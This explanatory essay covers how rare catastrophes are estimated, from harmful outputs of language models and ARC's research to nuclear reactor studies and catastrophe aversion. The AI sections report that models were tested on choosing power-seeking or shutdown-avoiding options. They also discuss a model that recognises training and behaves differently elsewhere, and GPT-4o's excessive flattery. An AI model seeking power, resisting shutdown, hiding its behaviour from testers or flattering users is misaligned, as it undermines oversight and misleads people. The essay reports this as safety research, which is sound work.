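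The elicitation probabilities were also approximate. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce it exactly. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a telltale word. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

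The researchers also tested for harmful behaviour that users had not requested. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and had it answer multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose that option under the worst set of instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A model may act differently with real tools than its quiz answers suggest, so these results are better evidence for the forecasting method than for how often a model would seek power.

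### Sampling from an altered model

Drawing thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate an elicitation probability with less. They use *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events that samples from a different distribution in which the event is common and then corrects for the difference. Here they sample from a copy of the model deliberately altered to give harmful answers much more often.

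Suppose a model can give only three answers to some request. The altered copy gives the same three answers with different probabilities.

| Answer | Original model | Altered copy | Original ÷ altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 30% | 0.000067 |

The original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, so 500 tries would most likely produce none. In 500 answers from the altered copy, about 100 will be harmful answer A and 150 will be harmful answer B. Each is weighted by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's, so each A counts as 0.0004 of a harmful answer and each B as 0.000067. The total is about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

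In general, the estimate from *k* answers is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the original model, *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered copy, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. Nobody has to know the harmful answers in advance. The tester draws an answer, and both models' probabilities for it can be calculated word by word.

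In the example, the estimate would typically be within about 7% of the truth, and ordinary sampling would need about two million answers to be as accurate. In practice, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. This reduction is much smaller than in the example because real answers are long, and the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer varies enormously from one answer to the next.

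That variation is also the method's main weakness. Suppose the original model has a third harmful answer, C, which it gives once in 10,000 tries, but the altered copy gives it only once in 100,000. The true risk is now twice as high. In 500 draws from the altered copy, C has a 99.5% chance of not appearing, in which case the estimate misses half the risk. If C does appear, it counts as 10 harmful answers and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The method is right on average over many runs, but a single run will probably give an estimate that is too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the altered copy close to the original and choosing the version whose estimates should vary least.

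They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and left out requests where none of those answers was harmful. The check is therefore reasonably good for probabilities down to about 1 in 1,000, weak around 1 in 10,000, and absent below that. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion. Estimates that small may be correct, but ordinary sampling on this scale cannot confirm them.

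### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

Importance sampling fails if the altered copy never produces the harm either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that testers can't trigger even once. It is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well in training because it has learned to recognise training, and would behave differently elsewhere. Such a model would probably make a mistake occasionally, but perhaps too rarely for any search to find.

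The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate the probability of a rare harmful output from the model's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all three is 10^−18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

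The independence assumption matters as much here as it did for the reactor's two backup pumps. If one input in a billion satisfied all three conditions at once, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate. ARC's researchers want to find dependencies like this by examining the model, without having to encounter such an input.

Early results were modest and came from very small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a particular word would be the model's first choice after random text, an event they could define exactly. The true probabilities, measured from about four billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method estimated them from about 65,000 runs. One method split the model's internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and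 recombined them in every possible way, turning 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. It beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still.

That ranking is open to question because of how the estimates were scored. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the word, so it estimated zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives a zero estimate an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that can handle zero estimates and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

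Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator that works on the model's internal state. It can treat a one-in-a-billion event as about nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened, and estimate them one at a time. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the less accurate method, though perhaps not if they have to investigate every alarm.

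ARC had a clearer success in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates what a simple neural network does without running it. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution of values, up to the output. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700.

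The networks in that experiment were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates structure that the current method does not track, and that extending it to trained networks will be much harder. ARC has since launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks. The calculation also needs a description of the inputs, which is easy to give for random numbers but very hard for everything people might type into a chatbot. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the organisation has spent very little time on this problem so far.

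In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are valuable enough that a 10% chance may justify the work, but no developer can use the method today to decide whether to release a model.

### Measuring rare conversations in real use

Once a model is public, its developer can study actual conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from such data that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07%, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures measure how many users were in distress, not how many the model harmed.

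The rates per message are even lower. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only 8% of its flags would be right. Counting flags would therefore give about 11 times the true rate. If an engineer then halved the rate of false alarms, the reported figure would fall by almost half, even though the true rate had not changed.

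OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases. People can correct for this by reviewing a sample of the flagged messages and a sample of the rest. The second sample needs to be much larger because, in this example, only about one unflagged message in 100,000 is a missed case.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations involving severe mental health symptoms. The updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower than 8%, so multiplying 8% by 560,000 users would probably greatly overestimate how many people ChatGPT answers badly each week, at about 45,000.

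This kind of test is like importance sampling without the correction. Angell and colleagues can convert their results back to the original model because they know how much more likely each answer was under the altered copy. OpenAI would need to know how much more likely each hard conversation was to appear in its test than in ordinary use, and nobody knows that exactly. The test is still a good way to compare two versions of a model, since both face the same conversations.

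OpenAI also estimated from real use that the update reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show the rate itself. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

### When the estimates stop applying

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts and that only their number will grow. They did not study changes in usage, and they note that people trying to misuse a model adapt to it. Ordinary changes in wording can also matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and not trying to trick the model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1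 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. If a million people a day made the original request, the model would give about one harmful answer a day. If 1% of them switched to the new wording, it would give about 1,900 a day.

A developer can include many rewordings in the test. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how dangerous the worst of the other 70% would be, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same original would have ended up in both groups. Predicting the danger of a new kind of request would be a harder test.

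Every method here needs a reliable judge to decide which outputs are harmful. Errors that hardly affect an average can overwhelm an estimate of a rare event, as with the detector that was wrong about 0.1% of ordinary messages. People don't provide a perfect standard either. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians whether particular answers were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Catastrophic actions are harder to judge, because a capable model might do harm in a way the judge doesn't recognise. ARC's plan depends on a "catastrophe detector" that has a reasonable chance of catching such actions, and its researchers say they don't yet know how to build one.

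Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, from models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning. They give a formula for whole conversations that multiplies the ratios from every turn, but its estimates could become very unstable. If the altered copy were twice as likely as the original to give each reply, a conversation of 20 replies would count for about a millionth of a case, and one with slightly different replies might count for thousands of times more. The tester would also need a realistic simulation of the user.

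Some harms build up slowly over a conversation. A chatbot might agree a little too readily with someone's delusion in each of 200 replies, and a judge that scored the replies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was too flattering in a similar way. OpenAI now tests long conversations separately, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

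## Can the probability of an unprecedented disaster be trusted?

Nobody can run a nuclear reactor for 10,000 lifetimes to see how often its core melts, the way researchers can send a language model the same request 10,000 times. To estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, people have to calculate it from the rates of smaller failures or ask experts. The nuclear industry has done both, and reactors have since had enough accidents to allow a rough check of the estimates.

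In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory warned that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the risk.

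### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and about $4 million. His team used event trees and fault trees to trace how an American water-cooled reactor could lose its cooling, and added up the probabilities. They estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year.

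The Reactor Safety Study calculated that most core melts would kill nobody. An accident that killed 1,000 people or more would happen about once in a million years across all 100 plants, roughly as often as a meteor would kill 1,000 people in an American city. The study said its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which for core melts gives a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor. It granted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but concluded that it had probably not missed one that would change the total much.

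The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were sure the study's team had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. For example, the team's weak treatment of common-cause failures made reactors look too safe, but it also made them look too dangerous by giving operators little credit for improvising, which a crew had done successfully during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

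Large US reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's figure was 200 times lower than this limit, so experience could do little to confirm it. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give much confidence that the true rate was far below the limit.

On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's summary, and its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to Congress the same day. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment building held and little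 radioactivity escaped. By the study's estimate, the chance of a melt that early in the industry's history was less than 2%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* then changed how environmental reviews dealt with severe accidents of very low probability.

### The estimate against the record

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The rate of core damage depends on what one counts.

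| Count | Accidents or reactors | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study's estimate | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| US reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| World, by accident (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| World, by reactor (three cores melted at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |

Counting partial meltdowns in older designs, such as the one at the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, would raise the worldwide rate further. All the observed rates are several times higher than the estimate, but this is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems.

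At the study's rate, US reactors would have had about a 22% chance of at least one core melt by now, so the one that occurred is not very surprising. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. Worldwide, at the study's rate, we would expect about one accident so far, with an 8% chance of three or more.

The study covered American water-cooled reactors. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with a graphite core and no Western-style containment building. Fukushima's reactors were an American type, but they stood on a coast with a much greater tsunami hazard than most US sites.

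Regulators and operators changed equipment and training after each accident, so the average over sixty years probably overstates today's risk. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to reactors in the year 2000 because it expected safety to improve. But the roughly 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core melt rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,200 per reactor-year, so the record cannot show how much safety has improved.

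Some of the study's defenders thought it had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it agreed with Lewis's group that the study had understated the uncertainty, and found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13. If core melts were 12 times rarer than 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, US reactors would have had only about a 2% chance of a melt in 5,000 reactor-years. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, argued from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. The record at the time could not support that claim, since even 3,000 reactor-years without a melt would exclude only rates above 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

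The study was probably too optimistic, perhaps by a factor of three to five, and its stated range was probably too narrow. That is a respectable result for a first attempt to calculate the probability of something nobody had seen. The experts of 1957 probably did worse. They expected about one large release per million reactor-years, and the world has had two in 20,000, though one came from a design they were not considering.

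### Estimates that differ a thousandfold

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA staff had put the chance of losing a shuttle at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher risk estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

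*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on and that the probabilities in such decisions often come from contested expert judgment. But one accident was enough to distinguish between the highest and lowest estimates. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% if the engineers were right and 1 in 4,000 if the managers were. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

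At Fukushima, the mistake was in one input, the maximum height of a tsunami. In the 1960s the plant's designers assumed that no tsunami there would exceed about 3.1 metres, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile. TEPCO later raised the figure to 5.7 metres. In 2008 its trial calculations produced a wave of more than 15 metres, but managers asked for further study and did not build a higher sea wall. The waves on 11 March 2011 were about 14 metres high and flooded most of the backup generators and their electrical panels. An analyst who took 5.7 metres as the maximum would have calculated far too low a chance of losing all the generators, even with perfect data on how often each one failed to start.

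### When the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an analysis gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of disaster, making the total about a hundred times the stated figure. Because almost all of the total comes from that possibility, it would hardly change if the analysis had given one in a trillion.

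The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. With the same chance of a flaw, a stated risk of 10% would stay at about 10%. Doubt about an argument could lower a probability as well as raise it, but a probability close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall.

Error rates in other work help show whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. These are rough comparisons, since a team of physicists checking a safety report is probably more careful than a busy ward. But careful specialists make mistakes too. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield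 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues wrote when some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that one collider, the RHIC in New York State, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The argument did turn out to have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower,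 at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw revealed no extra danger.

That outcome points to the formula's weak spot, the chance of disaster *if* the argument fails. A bad proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of a collider disaster were one in a billion even without the safety report, a flaw in the report would not raise it. Ord and colleagues say that few people have any real idea what number to use if the argument fails, and that assuming a very low one needs its own argument. That is fair, but it also means that the hundredfold increase in the example comes from a guess. The formula is better at showing that an estimate like one in a billion is overconfident than at supplying a replacement.

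A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's flaws. Physicists used several arguments to address fears that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create dangerous microscopic black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would keep an electric charge, and those already made by cosmic rays would have shown that they were harmless. If even that was wrong, dense stars that astronomers can still see would have been destroyed long ago, unless the black holes grew too slowly to threaten the Earth. All three arguments use related physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they give better grounds for confidence than an extremely small probability estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10^−40.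 No human argument is reliable enough to support such a precise figure, so it means little more than that the physicists thought the disaster could not happen.

### What assessments get right

A risk assessment can be wrong about a plant's total risk and still reveal its weakest part. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain valves contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and by 1978 operators had dealt with it wherever it applied. The team also found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect these findings. Six months later, a small leak, an unplanned shutdown and human error all contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

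A risk analysis can rank accidents correctly even when its estimate of their total probability is wrong. Suppose an analyst puts three kinds of accident at 1 in 30,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If all three are actually ten times more likely, the total is ten times too low, but the first is still the most likely and still the one to fix. The ranking can be wrong if some estimates are further off than others, or if an accident is missing from the list. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami would have ranked far too low.

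Lewis's group therefore recommended using the method more widely but advised against relying on the study's absolute numbers. Where data were poor, analysts could still map how an accident might develop, give bounds if they had them, and state what they could not quantify.

### Ranges and expert judgment

A range is better than a single number, but the one Rasmussen's team published was too narrow. People tend to base ranges on the uncertainties they know about, such as how often a valve sticks, and leave out the chance that the model is wrong.

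Expert judgment has a similar problem. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that racetrack odds closely match the results over many races. Bettors see thousands of races and soon learn from their mistakes, but experts on core melts have no comparable record to learn from. To compensate, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests experts on questions in their field whose answers the organiser knows. An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture the true value about 18 times. One who captures only ten is overconfident and gets little weight in the final estimate. The method favours experts who know the limits of their knowledge, but it cannot show that they know those limits equally well for an event unlike any they have studied.

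*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes breaking a scenario into steps and placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide. Assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Engineers can measure how often each component of a power station fails, but a modern AI system is harder to divide into parts that can be tested separately, and it may fail in ways the assessors did not consider. Broad bands reflect this uncertainty better than exact figures, but the uncertainty multiplies with each step. If a scenario needs five steps, and the probability of each could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the highest possible estimate for the whole scenario is 100,000 times the lowest. A developer may learn which step to work on, but not whether the whole scenario is likely enough to worry about.

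### Scenarios for harms that nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address AI catastrophes that are not on anyone's list. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and propose a routine for moving events from the last group into the second:

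1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it.
2. Separate underwriters, people who price risks for a living, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the overall risk, publishes it with the story, and starts again with another.

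The idea came from an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one example, the Treasury asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. No such attack had happened, but the details allowed them to calculate those losses. The Treasury did not ask them how likely the attack was, which is harder to estimate.

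Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write the disaster stories and another to estimate the probability of the events in them, because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. A sceptical underwriter can assign such an event a probability close to zero, so the process could calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

Their mathematical model compares this process with that of an analyst who notices imagined dangers only by chance. Suppose underwriters consider two scenarios: a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $50 billion loss, and a 1 in 200 chance per year of a $4 billion loss. Together they add $70 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who notices each scenario with 30% probability will, on average, count $21 million of this and miss $49 million.

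But the model assumes that the underwriters are right on average, so it cannot show that speculation is accurate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the answers cannot be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens, and that writers may keep returning to familiar kinds of story. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, although a failed power grid could bring down transport and banks. Publishing the stories could give ideas to criminals, or show a misaligned AI system which actions people are watching for.

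The total also grows with every new story, so an agency that keeps writing them could report a rising risk when the danger had not changed. Ten stories about car bombs in ten cities might describe ten separate risks or the same risk ten times, and someone has to decide which, as with the pipe breaks under Farmer's line. *Dark Speculation* proposes this method but does not test it. For now, the method is probably most useful for finding the point in a story where a cheap precaution would have stopped the disaster, which doesn't require a probability.

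### Where a small probability is still useful

A calculated probability needs to be most accurate when it is compared with a pass-or-fail limit, because the result depends on its absolute value. Rasmussen's central estimate would have met the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the top of his range, 1 in 4,000, would have failed. A limit also gives analysts an incentive to leave out possible accidents, because each omission lowers the total and makes the assessment more likely to pass.

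Choosing between two designs is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. An engineer deciding whether to add a third identical pump or one of a different kind can use the same uncertain failure rates for both options, and many of the errors will shift both estimates in the same direction. The comparison can still mislead if one design is new and its failures are less well known.

A published probability also lets outsiders see what the analysts assumed, if they can follow the calculations. Lewis's group found the Reactor Safety Study almost impossible to follow, and the study's summary, the part most people read, played down the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded sensibly. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff to send out the study only with the critical review and the new policy statement attached.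 Ten years later, the NRC published a draft of an improved assessment of five plants.

Regulators who still want a numerical limit can refuse to accept any probability lower than the evidence supports, as in the British guidance on nuclear software.

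## Is one large disaster worse than the same harm spread out?

A dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people has the same expected death toll as a hazard certain to kill one person. A regulator who counts only expected deaths would pay the same to remove either risk. Many people feel the regulator should pay more to remove the dam's risk, and any limit line steeper than −1 builds in that view. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this *catastrophe aversion*, which they define as preferring, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose possible death tolls vary less.

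Public reactions often seem to fit the definition. In 2000 a fire on a mountain train at Kaprun killed 155 people, and Austria held two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that few would call that a catastrophe.

A large disaster may do damage that a death count leaves out, and defenders of a single measure would add that damage to the expected loss. A much stronger claim is that deaths are worse just because they happen together, even if they have no further effects.

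### Harm beyond the deaths

Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only doctors are Ann and Bob. Under one plan, exactly one of them dies, with equal chances. Under another, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. The expected number of doctors killed is one under each plan. But if losing both doctors meant that 20 villagers would die before a new one arrived, the second plan would have an expected toll of 11 deaths (half of 22). Ordinary expected loss therefore ranks the concentrated risk as worse once the patients are counted, and no separate penalty for concentration is needed.

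The US president and vice president avoid flying together for a similar reason. The economist Thomas Schelling gave families the opposite advice. In his example, retold by Rheinberger and Treich, a family of four can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person has a 1 in 4 risk however they travel. If they take separate planes, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that all four die, leaving nobody in the family to mourn. It is hard to see the bunching of deaths as the harm in itself, because it is worse for a government but better for a family.

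A community's capacity to recover depends on who dies as well as how many. A mine collapse that kills 300 people from one town may leave it unable to recover, while an air crash that kills 300 passengers from 300 towns leaves every town able to function. If a country loses 1,000 engineers over forty years, the older ones can train their successors, but if it loses them all in a day, some of their knowledge may be lost permanently.

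The case for giving one large disaster extra weight is strongest when the survivors could not rebuild. Sunstein compared 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the US population. He argued that losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. That seems right, since the survivors might have no working hospitals, farms or government.

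The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction by putting a higher dollar value on each death. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, which gives $336 quadrillion. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, and Posner chose a higher figure to reflect the horror of extinction. His total still leaves out the lost future. Counting that loss separately would be clearer than covering it with a higher value for the people alive at the time.

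### Accidents as signals

Some analysts have scored an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α, with α above 1 to give large accidents extra weight. With α = 2, a dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people counts as much as 1,000 certain deaths in separate accidents. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no formula based only on *N* is good enough to guide policy, because an accident's effect on society depends heavily on what people think it reveals about future accidents. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, so any such formula scores it at zero, yet it damaged the nuclear industry more than most fatal accidents damage the industries involved. The paper proposed modelling the events that may follow an accident instead.

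A single accident can greatly increase the estimated risk of future ones. Suppose regulators think there is a 90% chance that a new type of reactor melts down once in 10,000 reactor-years and a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 500. If one melts down almost immediately, the probability of the higher rate should rise from 10% to 69%, because an early meltdown is 20 times more likely at that rate. The expected number of meltdowns over the next 1,000 reactor-years rises from about 0.3 to 1.4, whether or not the accident killed anyone. A fatal car crash, by contrast, is one of tens of thousands a year and hardly changes estimates of how dangerous the roads are.

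A regulator who uses this model could easily count the same danger twice. If the reactors were already bad, the accident did not cause the further meltdowns, and it may even save lives by prompting repairs. The accident does cause the public reaction, which can do harm of its own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, so many Americans drove instead of flying that road deaths rose substantially, according to research cited in *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022).

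People also react strongly to large disasters that give them no new information about the risk. Liang and colleagues pooled seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house on a map and lost points if a disaster hit it. In one village, disasters struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In another, they struck once in 10 rounds and hit 9%. Each house therefore had a 0.9% risk per round in both villages, and overall the students chose the two villages about equally often. But they were more likely to leave after a large disaster than after a small one, although the true odds were on the screen throughout. The students had only a few dollars at stake, so this is weak evidence about real disasters, but it is still a reason not to assume that a strong public reaction is a sensible response to new information.

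### The price of extra weight

Giving large accidents extra weight can mean accepting more deaths in total, as the earlier choice between road junctions and a dam showed. Suppose the government can afford only one of the two projects. Repairing the junctions would save ten people who would otherwise die one at a time. The dam has a 0.6% chance of killing 1,000 people, so strengthening it would save six lives in expectation. With α = 1.1, each death in the dam collapse counts about double, so the dam scores about 12 against 10 for the junctions, and the government chooses the dam. If it faced 1,000 independent choices like this and always chose the dam, it would save about 6,000 people and let 10,000 others die.

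The dam project might still be the better choice because a collapse would do other damage besides the deaths. That damage would have to be as bad as about 667 more deaths, since the project falls short by four lives and 0.6% of 667 is four. Critics can check this figure if a government states it, but they can't tell from an exponent of 1.1 what the extra weight is for.

In *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, Jackson and Kunreuther (1981) thought that large parts of the public could knowingly prefer an option with a greater expected loss if it seemed less likely to lead to a catastrophe.

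### Why sharing a risk equally makes a large toll more likely

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with the popular goal of sharing risk equally. The table shows four ways for Ann and Bob to face one expected death between them.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die | Chance that neither dies |
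|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A separate coin toss for each | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One coin toss picks who dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| One coin toss decides for both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Keeney compared arrangements like the top two, in which one person's fate does not affect the other's. The chance that both die is the product of their risks. For a fixed total risk, that product is largest when the risks are equal, so replacing certain death for Ann with a 50% risk for each person raises the chance of two deaths from zero to 25%. If 100 people each face an independent 1% risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Anyone who prefers this to one certain death, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must prefer a more variable death toll with the same average.

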